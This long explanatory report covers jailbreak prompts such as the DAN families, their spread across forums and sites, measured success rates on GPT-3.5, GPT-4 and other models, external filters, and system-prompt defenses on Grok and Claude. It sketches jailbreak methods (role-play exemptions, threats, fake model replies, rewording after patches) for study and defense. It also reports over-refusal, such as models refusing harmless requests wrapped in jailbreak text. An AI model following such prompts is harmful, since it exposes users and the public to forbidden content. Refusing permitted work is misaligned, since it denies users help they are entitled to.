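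On average, the small families appeared on two sources, lasted 42 days and were shared by two accounts. The large ones appeared on seven sources, lasted 208 days and were shared by 24 accounts. Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread the prompts that work and drop the rest. Their tests partly support this. On GPT-3.5, 27% of the prompts they tested from large families succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of a sample from the smaller families. But the average success rates were much closer, at 68.5% and 64.4%, so many prompts that worked well never became popular.

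New families usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The team measured these lags from the first appearances in its own data, which can differ from the real dates. For example, the Basic family first appears in the data on January 8, 2023, on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, although Walker had posted DAN on r/ChatGPT in mid-December. The team's prompts from r/ChatGPT begin only in February.

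A family of prompts called "Anarchy" started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The team found Discord comments in which users asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks each month. This was largely due to the growth of one site, FlowGPT, though Shen and colleagues describe it as a change in users' habits. Their data from the other two websites, Jailbreak Chat and AIPRM, ends in May and June. Three of the six Discord servers have no prompts in the collection after September, so part of the shift may come from other sources no longer contributing prompts. Unlike forum posts, the newer websites let users package a jailbreak with a model and release the two as a service, so visitors no longer had to copy and paste anything. About 90% of the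 jailbreaks on FlowGPT were meant for GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3% for GPT-4. The team reported its concerns to FlowGPT, whose security staff began an investigation.

### How much a jailbreak added

To test whether the prompts worked, the team had GPT-4 write questions that a model should refuse, 30 for each of 13 scenarios from OpenAI's usage policies, including fraud, hate speech and tailored legal advice. The team chose five prompts from each of the 11 large families: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two at random. It put every question to each model five times with every prompt, for a total of 13 × 30 × 5 × 11 × 5, or 107,250, attempts per model.

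The paper calls one of its six models "ChatGPT (GPT-3.5)", but the team tested the March 1, 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 rather than the ChatGPT app. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that does not change and stays available through the API until the provider retires it. The results may therefore not match what users of the app saw at the time.

The team had too many replies to read them all, so they used ChatGLM, a small open model that was also one of the six under test, to judge them. A reply counted as a success if it answered the question instead of refusing or merely describing the topic. ChatGLM's labels matched human labels on about 90% of 400 sampled replies. Its other published scores imply that it labeled roughly one in seven non-answers as answers. These errors probably involved vague replies, since it hardly ever labeled GPT-3.5's replies to plain questions about fraud as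 answers.

The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 in six of the scenarios and the average over all 13.

| Scenario | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Health advice | 60.0% | 61.6% | 99.3% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
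| All 13 scenarios | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the "forbidden" questions without a jailbreak and 68.5% with an average one, an increase of 27.5 percentage points. The 99.8% figure appears to combine the best prompt for each scenario, but the best single prompt did almost as well, at 99.4%.

The gain from jailbreaking varied sharply by scenario. In six scenarios (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations), an average jailbreak raised the share of questions GPT-3.5 answered from about 9% to about 60%. In the other seven, GPT-3.5 already answered 69% of plain questions, and a jailbreak added only about 7 points.

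Many questions in the second group were harmless, such as one asking how to structure a will to minimize inheritance tax. OpenAI's policy at the time restricted customers from offering tailored legal advice without review by a qualified person, but that rule covered how customers ran their services, and the model evidently had little training to refuse such questions. Wei and colleagues' test used much more dangerous material, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the plain requests in it.

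A jailbreak could even reduce compliance. GPT-3.5 readily wrote campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined to while playing a character from a sexual role-play prompt, explaining that writing emails was not the character's purpose. Such replies helped lower the success rate for political lobbying below its baseline.

GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5. It answered 44.2% of the questions when they were asked plainly and 68.5% with an average jailbreak. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models. Most of the prompts were not written for Google's PaLM 2, and an average jailbreak added less than 3 percentage points there, though the best still reached 91%. Dolly, an open model that its developer had not trained with human feedback, answered 85.7% of the plain questions, so jailbreaks could add little.

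### Online for months, then suddenly useless

The team ran the same test on two later snapshots of GPT-3.5. It also tested 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller families.

| Snapshot of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | 55 prompts from large families | 129 prompts from smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

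The June version was almost as vulnerable as the March one. But on the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from large families (about 71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had been most effective before.

The model answered as many plain questions as before, so it had not become stricter in general, but adding a jailbreak now made an answer less likely than asking plainly. GPT-3.5 refused to add one and one when the question came inside one of the failed prompts. Wei and colleagues saw Claude similarly refuse a harmless request wrapped in a role-play jailbreak. In both cases the safeguard seems to have reacted to the jailbreak text around the request. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it, but they could not tell from outside whether it was new training or a separate filter in front of the model.

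The protection was also incomplete. Three prompts from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time, and lightly rewording the others restored much of their effect.

One of the five prompts that had jailbroken both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been online for over 240 days. People could have kept posting it or left it up whether or not it still worked. Conversely, the Basic family of DAN prompts stopped appearing in the collection after October 11, 2023, almost four weeks before the November update.

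Shen and colleagues suggest that the Basic family died out because OpenAI kept patching against it. Their tests do not clearly support this, because average success barely changed between March and June. OpenAI may have patched the app before the API snapshots, or users may have moved on to newer prompts. "Died out" here means that no new copies or variants turned up in 14 sources, not that the old posts disappeared.

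For a while, the same prompt could also succeed on one snapshot of GPT-3.5 and fail on another. The test included the latest prompt from each large family, and some of those prompts date from mid-December 2023, so the team must still have been using the March snapshot after the November update.

### Early filters

The team also tested the March snapshot with three external filters. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a classifier that developers can call to check a reply for content such as violence, sexual material, hate and harassment. The OpenChatKit moderation model, from the company Together, checks both the question and the reply. NeMo-Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, uses a language model to screen the question before it reaches the chatbot.

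None of the three safeguards helped much against the 55 prompts as a whole. The average success rate fell from 68.5% to 59.4% with OpenAI's filter, 65.5% with OpenChatKit and 66.6% with NeMo-Guardrails. NeMo-Guardrails used the same March snapshot of GPT-3.5 for screening that the prompts were designed to jailbreak.

OpenAI's filter did much better against the best single prompt, cutting its success rate from 99.4% to 56.3%. The largest reductions came on health, legal and financial questions, even though these seem far from hate or violence, possibly because some of the strongest prompts also made the model abusive. More than 22% of replies to the "Toxic" family of prompts contained toxic language, compared with 0.01% for the "Basic" family. The filter may have flagged answers about joint pain because they contained insults, while letting through the same advice in polite language.

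Shen and colleagues blame the filters' training data, which limits what a classifier can recognize. In one example, GPT-3.5 suggested slurs that a user could write but did not compose a hateful sentence itself. The team tested 2023 filters that it had added to one model from outside, so the results show little about the classifiers that providers have since built into their own services.

### Copies, guides and a banned forum

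Once a prompt has spread this widely, no single site controls whether people can find it. Shen and colleagues put their collection on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and planned to update it twice a year. The appendix of their paper also reproduces several prompts. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) still lists the paper among the sources of its jailbreak attacks, more than two years after the collection ends. Know Your Meme preserves the history of DAN's versions for general readers.

 

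Guides for web searchers also keep old prompts easy to find. Gorrell's article on DAN 5.0 has "How To" in its title, although he got little out of the prompt himself. Pillar Security's undated list, *Top 5 AI Jailbreaking Communities to Follow*, directs readers to r/ChatGPTJailbreak for attempts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and pages like it can stay online after the forums they recommend have closed.

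r/ChatGPTJailbreak had gained 12,800 members in its first six months, by Shen and colleagues' account. It had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it on December 18, 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site. Visitors found a notice that the forum had violated Rule 8. In an archived copy of its rules that predates the ban, Reddit tells users not to break the site or interfere with its normal use.

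It is hard to see how sharing prompts for other companies' chatbots would break Reddit. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that the prompts might interfere with Reddit's deals to supply data to companies such as OpenAI, but offers no evidence. RoboRhythms also reports the ban in an unsigned blog post, *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, and complains that Reddit gave no detailed justification. Neither account quotes Reddit beyond the notice, so the ban is better established than the reason for it. It is unclear whether Reddit has since reversed the ban.

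PiunikaWeb links the ban to a change in the terms of X (formerly Twitter). The new terms reportedly forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection to override safety controls, and users who break them could lose their accounts. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) confirms that new terms were to take effect on January 15, 2026, and that they changed the enforcement provisions. As PiunikaWeb describes the clause, it covers people who carry out a jailbreak, but it is less clear whether it covers people who post a prompt for someone else's model. PiunikaWeb also says that GitHub was removing repositories, without naming any, and that this looks like a coordinated effort, though two companies acting in the same week is weak evidence of coordination.

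PiunikaWeb reports that displaced users were already moving to Discord. Two days after the ban, someone registered a website with the forum's name. The site runs on Lemmy, open-source software for Reddit-style forums, and URLert, an automated website-profiling service, describes it as a place to share prompts for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The name and date suggest that it is a successor, though different people may run it. It ranked around 1.8 millionth among the world's websites, so it had probably not regained the Reddit forum's audience.

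### Should researchers publish jailbreaks?

Shen and colleagues recognize that their work could help people misuse models, but they decided that raising awareness mattered more because providers and researchers need to know about a weakness to build better safeguards. Before publishing, they sent their findings to OpenAI, FlowGPT and the developers of three of the open models. Only Vicuna's developers had acknowledged the findings by the time they submitted the paper.

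The November update is a good argument for their decision. OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it, and outsiders could measure its effect only because they had a large set of prompts to run before and after the update. The set also revealed which prompts the safeguard missed, including some from families too small to notice by browsing a forum. If a provider collected the prompts itself, the public would have to take its word for the results.

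Shen and colleagues chose to study prompts from forums partly because anyone can find and use them without technical skill. A public, organized collection makes this even easier, which is an argument against publishing one. The collection also includes material from Discord servers, where some users had asked others not to pass prompts on. Publication may therefore have given a few prompts a wider audience than their writers wanted, including people who meant harm.

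The harm from jailbreak prompts staying online depends on whether they still work. A collection of prompts that mostly fail helps an attacker little, but it is also a weaker test for a defender. If a provider has trained its model to reject those exact texts, a good score may not indicate how the model handles reworded versions. The November snapshot already had this problem, since it rejected familiar prompts even when the request inside them was a harmless sum, yet could still fail when someone changed the wording.

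Taking down a forum involves a similar trade-off. RoboRhythms argues that a ban leaves the chatbots' weaknesses in place and makes them harder to study. The post offers no data, but the Anarchy family provides some support, since its prompts circulated on Discord for more than three months before they reached the public sites in the collection. On the other hand, casual users who can't find a prompt may give up, though nobody has measured how many do.

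Some researchers now publish only part of what they use. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) prints four prompt templates so that others can repeat its experiments, but it includes none of the harmful replies and recommends access controls for the files that would run the attacks. Its tests used only open-weight models on the researchers' own machines. Researchers can also report jailbreaks privately through bounty programs. OpenAI was considering one in 2023, and Anthropic has since run one. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) drew some of its 28 jailbreaks from submissions to Anthropic's program.

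## The ChatGPT API of March 2023 and independent chat programs

Users wrote the first DAN prompts for ChatGPT's website because it was the only way to reach the model until OpenAI opened it to developers on March 1, 2023. Before then, even subscribers paying $20 a month had to use the web interface, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023). OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes the API model, gpt-3.5-turbo, as the same model that ran in ChatGPT.

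OpenAI had sold API access to earlier models for years, but those took a block of plain text and continued it. The ChatGPT API took a list of labeled messages, which could include a system message. The caller wrote that message, so the caller rather than OpenAI now instructed the model. The caller could also leave it out. The sample call in OpenAI's announcement has no system message, only a user's question about the company's mission.

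Developers using the API could leave out the app's system prompt, but that prompt contained no rules about bombs, slurs or malware. Users had already got ChatGPT to reveal the short prompt, and OpenAI's developer documentation confirmed the wording. It gave the model its name and maker, asked for concise answers, and supplied the training data's end date and the current date. The current date probably explains how DAN could name the right day in December 2022. ChatGPT's refusals in early 2023 must therefore have come mainly from its training, which also shaped replies sent through the API.

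### What a new system message could do

Max Woolf, a machine learning engineer, tried out the new system message that month by casting the model as GLaDOS, the malevolent computer in the *Portal* video games. His prompt required a flat, insulting manner and told the model never to call itself an AI language model. It also told the model never to refuse a question, except that GLaDOS had to refuse to discuss race or gender. The prompt threatened the model with death, as DAN 5.0 had a month earlier.

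The model played the part. Woolf also found that a different system message could stop ChatGPT from refusing requests on the grounds that it was only an AI language model. His example was asking the model to talk about itself. He showed no dangerous requests and gave no counts, so his examples show that the model's manner changed and that it dropped some habitual refusals, but not that its safety training had failed. His other two demonstrations were a program that named the emotion in a piece of text and one that designed cards for the game *Magic: The Gathering*.

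OpenAI wrote in its documentation at the time that the system message had little impact on the current model. This is compatible with what Woolf saw. Training does little to keep a model from changing its tone, so even a weak influence may be enough to change it, whereas an instruction to help with a crime has to overcome training against doing so. The system message already had more influence on GPT-4, where Wei and colleagues' evil-confidant prompt worked only as a system message.

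### Who uses independent frontends, and why

The first independent frontends with large audiences came from companies. Snap used the new API to build My AI, a chatbot for Snapchat subscribers, and the study service Quizlet used it to build a tutor. Such companies write their own system prompts, often to limit what the chatbot will discuss.

Hobbyists and programmers wrote frontends too. Willison tested GPT-5 in 2025 with his own command-line program. SillyTavern, a free, open-source program for role-play, runs on the user's computer and sends text to the provider or open-weight model the user chooses. The user and the model each write one side of a story. Each character comes as a "card", a file with a name, a personality, a setting and usually an opening line. The program places this text in the prompt. People share cards on sites such as Chub, where visitors can also chat with the characters.

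A character card works much like an official app's system prompt. Like a DAN-style prompt, it gives the model a character to play, but a DAN-style prompt also says that the character is exempt from the rules. A card for a bad-tempered pirate changes only the model's voice, though some cards include the exemption as well.

Cost is one ordinary reason to use such a program. OpenAI charged $0.002 per thousand tokens in March 2023, so the price of a month's subscription bought ten million tokens. Long conversations use tokens quickly because the program resends the earlier exchanges with every new message. Twenty exchanges of 500 tokens each come to about 105,000 tokens, or 21 cents. A light user could save most of the subscription fee, but someone who writes long stories with an expensive model may pay more than a subscriber.

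Privacy is another reason to use an independent chat program. When OpenAI announced the API, it said it would no longer train on data that customers submitted through it unless they opted in, and that it would keep the data for 30 days by default. A chat program can also store conversations on the user's own computer, but the provider still receives every message unless the model itself runs on the user's machine.

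An independent frontend can also offer models from several companies, including some that the official app has dropped or never had. GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October 2026, is available through the API but not in ChatGPT's ordinary chat, according to Releasebot's collection of the company's announcements, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Fiction writers also get more control over the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets developers send any sequence of messages, including replies attributed to the model that it never wrote. A role-play program can therefore let its user rewrite a character's last line and continue from there. The model is supposed to give such replies no authority as instructions.

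It is hard to count how many people want forbidden content, because much of this software runs on private computers and keeps no central record. The nearest evidence is a set of prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered in 2023. Only about 9% were jailbreaks, even though the team deliberately included forums devoted to jailbreaking. The prompts came from chatbot users in general, so the share among users of independent frontends could be higher or lower.

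Interest in sexual material is considerable. On OpenAI's community forum, a thread asking whether a new *Model Spec* would bring "NSFW ChatGPT" had drawn more than 94,000 views, while the other four threads listed under the same tag had about 1,500 between them. Chub and similar sites host a good deal of erotic role-play. Some of it breaks providers' rules, depending on the provider, the content and the ages of the characters. People also build frontends specifically to get around refusals, as on FlowGPT, where users packaged jailbreaks with a model.

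### Old models stay on the API

API customers can often choose an older version of a model, while people using the official app get whichever version the provider is running that day. When OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API, it released a dated snapshot alongside the general name gpt-3.5-turbo, which would always point to the version OpenAI currently recommended. It promised to support the snapshot until at least June 1, 2023.

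Developers have good reason to want a fixed snapshot, because a company that has tested its product with one version does not want the product's behavior to change overnight. But a snapshot also keeps the refusal training it was released with, including weaknesses that the provider has since repaired.

The prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked far better on that first snapshot than on the November 2023 version, and customers could apparently still call the first snapshot weeks after OpenAI had fixed the newer version. The team did not determine whether the fix was new training or a separate filter. A filter over all API traffic would have blocked the prompts on both versions, so the safeguard must have been specific to the newer one.

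OpenAI still offers some models through the API after removing them from ChatGPT. It removed its reasoning model o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026 and GPT-5.5 in October, and according to Releasebot, API access did not change in either case. GPT-4 left the API on October 23, 2026, more than three and a half years after its release.

Older models have weaker safeguards, but they are also less dangerous. A model from 2023 knows less and writes worse code than its successors, so a forbidden answer from it is likely to be less useful. Users can also call an old snapshot only until the provider retires it. Retirement stops people from using jailbreak prompts on that model, but it also prevents researchers outside the company from repeating published tests on it.

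### What the caller takes on

OpenAI used to review applications before developers could launch them. It dropped this requirement in March 2023, saying that better automated monitoring had made the change possible. Developers could then release a chatbot to the public without anyone at OpenAI having looked at its system prompt.

API customers still had to accept OpenAI's terms and usage policies. The *Model Spec* defines a developer as a customer of the API, so a hobbyist who pays for a key and talks only to characters they invented is a developer too. The policies apply to their private role-play as they do to a company's product. Anyone who opens a frontend to other people also has to deal with misuse by those users, since OpenAI may act against the account that holds the key. Stolen keys and relays complicate this, because the person who breaks the rules is then not the one who accepted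 them.

People who use OpenAI's models through someone else's frontend lose some assurances that OpenAI gives only for its own consumer products, including easy access to safety-critical information and openness about the important rules behind the model's behavior. A visitor to a character site may not know what the site has told the model. OpenAI responds that people who want a transparent version can always use ChatGPT.

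OpenAI has brought back a form of prior approval for its most sensitive models, so an ordinary API key is not enough to use them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes Daybreak, a cybersecurity program with two tiers of access, both limited to approved defenders. GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for the life sciences, also requires approval of both the organization and its users.

### Hidden text in API calls

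A call with no system message does not always reach the bare model. When Willison tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave the correct date without his supplying it.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to produce what looks like the full hidden prompt. It included the date and statements that someone was reaching the model through an API and that software might need to read the reply. It also set the level of detail to 3 out of 10, a default that developers could change. None of the extracted text concerned safety.

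Willison could not extract the prompt himself but thought it was probably accurate. It used the unusual word "oververbosity", which he also found in prompts leaked from ChatGPT. When he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting, the reply gave a value of about 3 out of 10. The number is better evidence than the word because he had not mentioned a number in his question.

He also supposed that the hidden prompt takes priority over whatever the caller writes. His experiment doesn't test this, because he asked only for French, and a model can give the date in French while following both prompts. A proper test would need conflicting instructions.

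Even a harmless hidden line in the prompt can interfere with testing. A thread titled "OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations" was still active on OpenAI's community forum in February 2026. A developer who repeats a test on a fixed model snapshot expects to send the same input each time, but the injected date changes every day. Jailbreak researchers who report using "no system prompt" can therefore only mean that they didn't add one themselves.

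### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI published the current *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model should work out what each party wants and use judgment where its understanding is incomplete. OpenAI does not intend the model to obey instructions literally.

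The update revised the explanation of this chain of command. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy itself fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 version set out five levels.

| Level | Who sets the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the *Model Spec* and its detailed policies | Nobody, including OpenAI through a system message |
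| System | OpenAI, in the *Model Spec*, its policies or a system message | OpenAI |
| Developer | The API customer, or OpenAI as a default | OpenAI; developers can override the defaults |
| User | The end user, or OpenAI as a default | OpenAI and the developer; users can override the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Developers and users, even by implication |

The lowest level leaves plenty of room for role-play. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing. Role-play cannot override a root rule, whatever is written on the character card.

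OpenAI can vary its system-level rules by product and by user characteristics such as age. It may therefore apply stricter rules to a teenager in ChatGPT than to an API call, even if the model's weights are the same. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude within those rules because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors.

The update also addresses callers who claim in a system prompt that nothing in the conversation is real. Thezvi reports a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. He finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects, since direct effects are just as real.

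### How Anthropic ranks them, and calls with no system prompt

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution names three parties: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are the companies and individuals who use Claude through the API, usually giving it instructions in the system prompt. Claude should treat an operator somewhat like a reasonably trusted employer, and a user somewhat like a reasonably trusted adult member of the public. Trust generally decreases from Anthropic to operators to users, but the ranking is not strict. For example, operators can give Claude another name and personality, but they cannot turn it against users' basic interests.

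OpenAI and Anthropic handle calls without a system prompt differently. The October 2025 *Model Spec* treats developer and user messages alike unless a conversation contains both, in which case the developer's carry more weight. Without a developer message, only OpenAI's rules and defaults rank above the user's request. The 2026 update kept this hierarchy, which suggests that this still holds. Anthropic has Claude infer from the missing prompt that the call probably came through the API, and act as a good general collaborator for the kind of person likely to be using it.

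That inference will sometimes be wrong. The user of a frontend that sends no system prompt may be a professional programmer or a teenager with a parent's API key, and the model receives the same kind of message from both. Under either company's document, the caller gets the model's default behavior, and the root rules or hard constraints still apply.

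## Tests with and without a system prompt

ChatGPT's system prompt in early 2023 contained no safety rules, but providers have since added such rules to the system prompts of some of their apps. Researchers can measure the effect of these rules by sending a model the same requests with and without the rules in its prompt.

### The self-reminder experiment

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They placed similar short texts before and after the user's message, telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. They took the idea from psychology, where a self-reminder is a cue people set for themselves to help them stick to an intended behavior. The method changes only the text the model receives, so it needs no further training.

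The team began with 76 prompts from Jailbreak Chat. They dropped two that needed manual work for each new request, and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time on an undefended ChatGPT. They combined these with ten harmful requests, some for misinformation and some for things like scam emails or malware, and ran the resulting 580 test cases five times on each model. "ChatGPT" here means the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, which Shen and colleagues also tested.

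| Model | Success rate without the reminder | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The reminder prevented about 70% of the successful attacks on GPT-3.5 but only about 20% of those on Vicuna, an open model whose developers put little emphasis on values in training. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder helps only if the model has already learned the values mentioned in it. If they are right, a system prompt can strengthen refusal training but is a poor substitute for it.

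The team had discarded the prompts that rarely worked, so the 67.2% figure does not describe a typical jailbreak of the time. The experiment may also overstate how well an app's system prompt can prevent jailbreaks. An app puts its system prompt before the conversation, but the reminder in the experiment surrounded the user's message, and it worked less well when the team used only its first or second half.

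The reminder mostly worked against two attacks in which the attacker told the model to ignore the surrounding instructions. It worked much less well against a multi-step attack designed to extract email addresses, which included a fake reply from ChatGPT agreeing to the jailbreak. For one set of addresses, the reminder lowered that attack's success rate only from 93% to 80%, while it lowered a simpler jailbreak's rate from 63% to 21%.

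The reminder had little effect on ordinary performance. On most of 12 standard language tasks, such as summarizing and translating, scores with and without it differed by less than two points. The largest loss was about four points, on a task where the reminder seemed to make the model choose "neutral" too often. But these tasks did not include harmless questions about sensitive subjects, which a cautious model is most likely to refuse by mistake.

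In a later test on GPT-3.5, *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) found a smaller benefit, with the reminder reducing the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%. The two studies used different attacks and requests, so the smaller benefit doesn't mean that the defense weakened over time. Researchers still use the reminder as a point of comparison, as in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026). However, *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) found that it did not reliably stop attacks on diffusion language models, which fill in gaps across a text instead of writing it from left to right.

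### Why Meta dropped Llama 2's default prompt

Meta originally supplied a default system prompt with the chat versions of Llama 2, its 2023 open-weight model. The prompt instructed the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and prohibited many kinds of content, including anything harmful, unethical, racist or illegal.

Users reported that the model was refusing questions it should have answered. In response, Meta recommended that developers stop using the prompt by default, but kept the text as an example for those who wanted to experiment. It explained that overly broad instructions to be cautious can cause false refusals. Meta said it based the recommendation on evaluation and analysis, but gave no figures.

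Meta had evidently decided that the extra caution was not worth the harmless requests it blocked. Xie and colleagues could not have detected this drawback with their language tasks.

### Grok 4 and a refusal policy in the prompt

xAI relied much more on the system prompt for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company put its basic refusal policy there, along with a warning about jailbreaks. The policy told the model to decline requests that showed a clear intent to cause severe harm, such as violent crime or fraud. xAI found that the model reasoned explicitly about the policy and refused far more harmful requests when the prompt contained it. The company published no figures for the model without the policy.

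SplxAI, an AI security vendor, tested Grok 4 without a system prompt. The model followed hostile instructions in more than 99% of prompt injection attempts and scored 0.42% on the firm's safety tests, where a higher score is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also without a system prompt, scored 18.04%. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Dorian Granoša, who leads the firm's red-team research, said Grok without a system prompt was unsuitable for businesses. With a hardened system prompt, Grok 4 reached near-perfect scores. SplxAI has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, but xAI also says the system prompt plays a large role.

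xAI's card compares the app and the API directly. It also tests jailbreaks in both the user's message and the system message. The table shows how often the model answered requests that it should have refused, with results from two later cards.

| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak in user's message | Jailbreak in system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, web app | 0% | 1% | Not tested |
| Grok 4, API | 0% | 0% | 1% |
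| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The app and the API were almost equally resistant in xAI's figures, which is consistent with SplxAI's result. xAI presents the figures as results with its safeguards in place, and it appears to have supplied the refusal policy on the API too. If so, the app and the API had the same protective text. xAI and SplxAI also used different attacks and scoring.

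xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) corrects an error in the earlier results. xAI had meant to test requests in six languages but had evaluated only the English ones. The higher rates for plain requests to Grok 4.1 therefore do not show that it was less safe than Grok 4.

Grok 4.1 answered fewer requests with a jailbreak than without one. GPT-3.5 did the same in November 2023, apparently because a safeguard reacted to the jailbreak text. Grok 4.1's result could also be due to the choice of test requests. xAI describes the jailbreak test as measuring whether the model answers requests it would previously have refused, so the company may have left out requests the model already answered without a jailbreak.

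xAI later moved more of the refusal policy into training. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model on examples of reasoning about the policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) credits safety training with teaching the model to refuse, while system prompts mainly encourage honesty and discourage needless refusals. They still give special attention to weapons of mass destruction. Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of requests it should have refused under a range of jailbreaks, some in the user's message and others in the system message.

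### Claude with and without its app's prompt

In June 2026, Anthropic published more detailed results in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5. It tested the model alone and with a nearly final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, its consumer app. Anthropic turned off its production safeguards, such as classifiers, in both conditions, so the test isolates the prompt's effect much better than comparing the finished app with the API would.

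| Test | Sonnet 4.6, no prompt | Sonnet 4.6, app's prompt | Sonnet 5, no prompt | Sonnet 5, app's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: safe replies | 97.71% | 98.29% | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Harmless requests: refusals | 0.40% | 0.99% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Child safety, single requests: safe replies | 99.94% | 99.96% | 99.95% | 99.89% |
| Child safety, long conversations: appropriate conduct | 92% | 85% | 88% | 96% |
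| Suicide and self-harm, single requests: safe replies | 99.65% | 99.67% | 98.80% | 99.82% |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations: appropriate conduct | 74% | 82% | 63% | 90% |
| Disordered eating, single requests: safe replies | 97.21% | 98.63% | 97.10% | 99.55% |

Sonnet 5 handled nearly 97% of harmful requests safely with no system prompt, so its training provided most of the protection. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Adding the system prompt reduced unsafe replies from about 34 per thousand to 8. Many of the unsafe replies without it concerned illegal drugs, where advice meant to reduce harm sometimes included specific doses.

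The prompt also made Sonnet 5 refuse about ten more of every thousand harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which were not a sample of everyday use. At these rates, if an app received more than about three such harmless requests for every harmful one, the needless refusals the prompt caused would outnumber the unsafe replies it prevented. The prompt could still be worthwhile, since an unsafe reply may do far more damage than a needless refusal.

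The prompt mattered most in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Another Claude model played the user, with a character, goals and tactics that Anthropic's experts had specified. Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately throughout 63% of the conversations without the prompt and 90% with it. The improvement is well beyond the margins of error, which were 10 and 6 points respectively. Claude Fable 5 improved more, from 58% to 96%.

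Without the app's system prompt, Sonnet 5 often detected an early sign of distress but did not consistently act on it later in the conversation. The prompt reduced this problem but did less to stop the model from suggesting a diagnosis, usually depression, that the user had not mentioned. Anthropic recommends that API developers add similar instructions wherever users might be in distress. A frontend without them may give these users worse help even if nobody is trying to get around a refusal. The app also displays a crisis banner in relevant conversations, and a frontend's developer would have to provide a substitute.

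The system prompt made no measurable difference on single harmful requests about child safety, which both models almost always handled safely. In long conversations on the same subject, Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 92% (±3 points) without the prompt to 85% (±4 points) with it. Anthropic found that the current prompt was sometimes more permissive about fiction and other creative requests, which might help explain the drop, although that finding came from tests of Sonnet 5.

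On a small number of role-play requests related to violent extremism, Sonnet 5 was more willing than Sonnet 4.6 to write persuasive material in the voice of a character. The app's system prompt mitigated this. These tests did not use a standard set of DAN-style prompts, so they do not measure how well the system prompt protects Claude against such prompts.

### What the prompt governs

Providers use system prompts mainly for behavior that varies with the product or requires judgment over a whole conversation, including tone, formatting, product information and political balance. xAI reports that adding instructions to Grok 4's system prompt sharply reduced its political bias. Anthropic tests Claude's even-handedness with its public system prompt in place and encourages API developers to use the same or similar wording.

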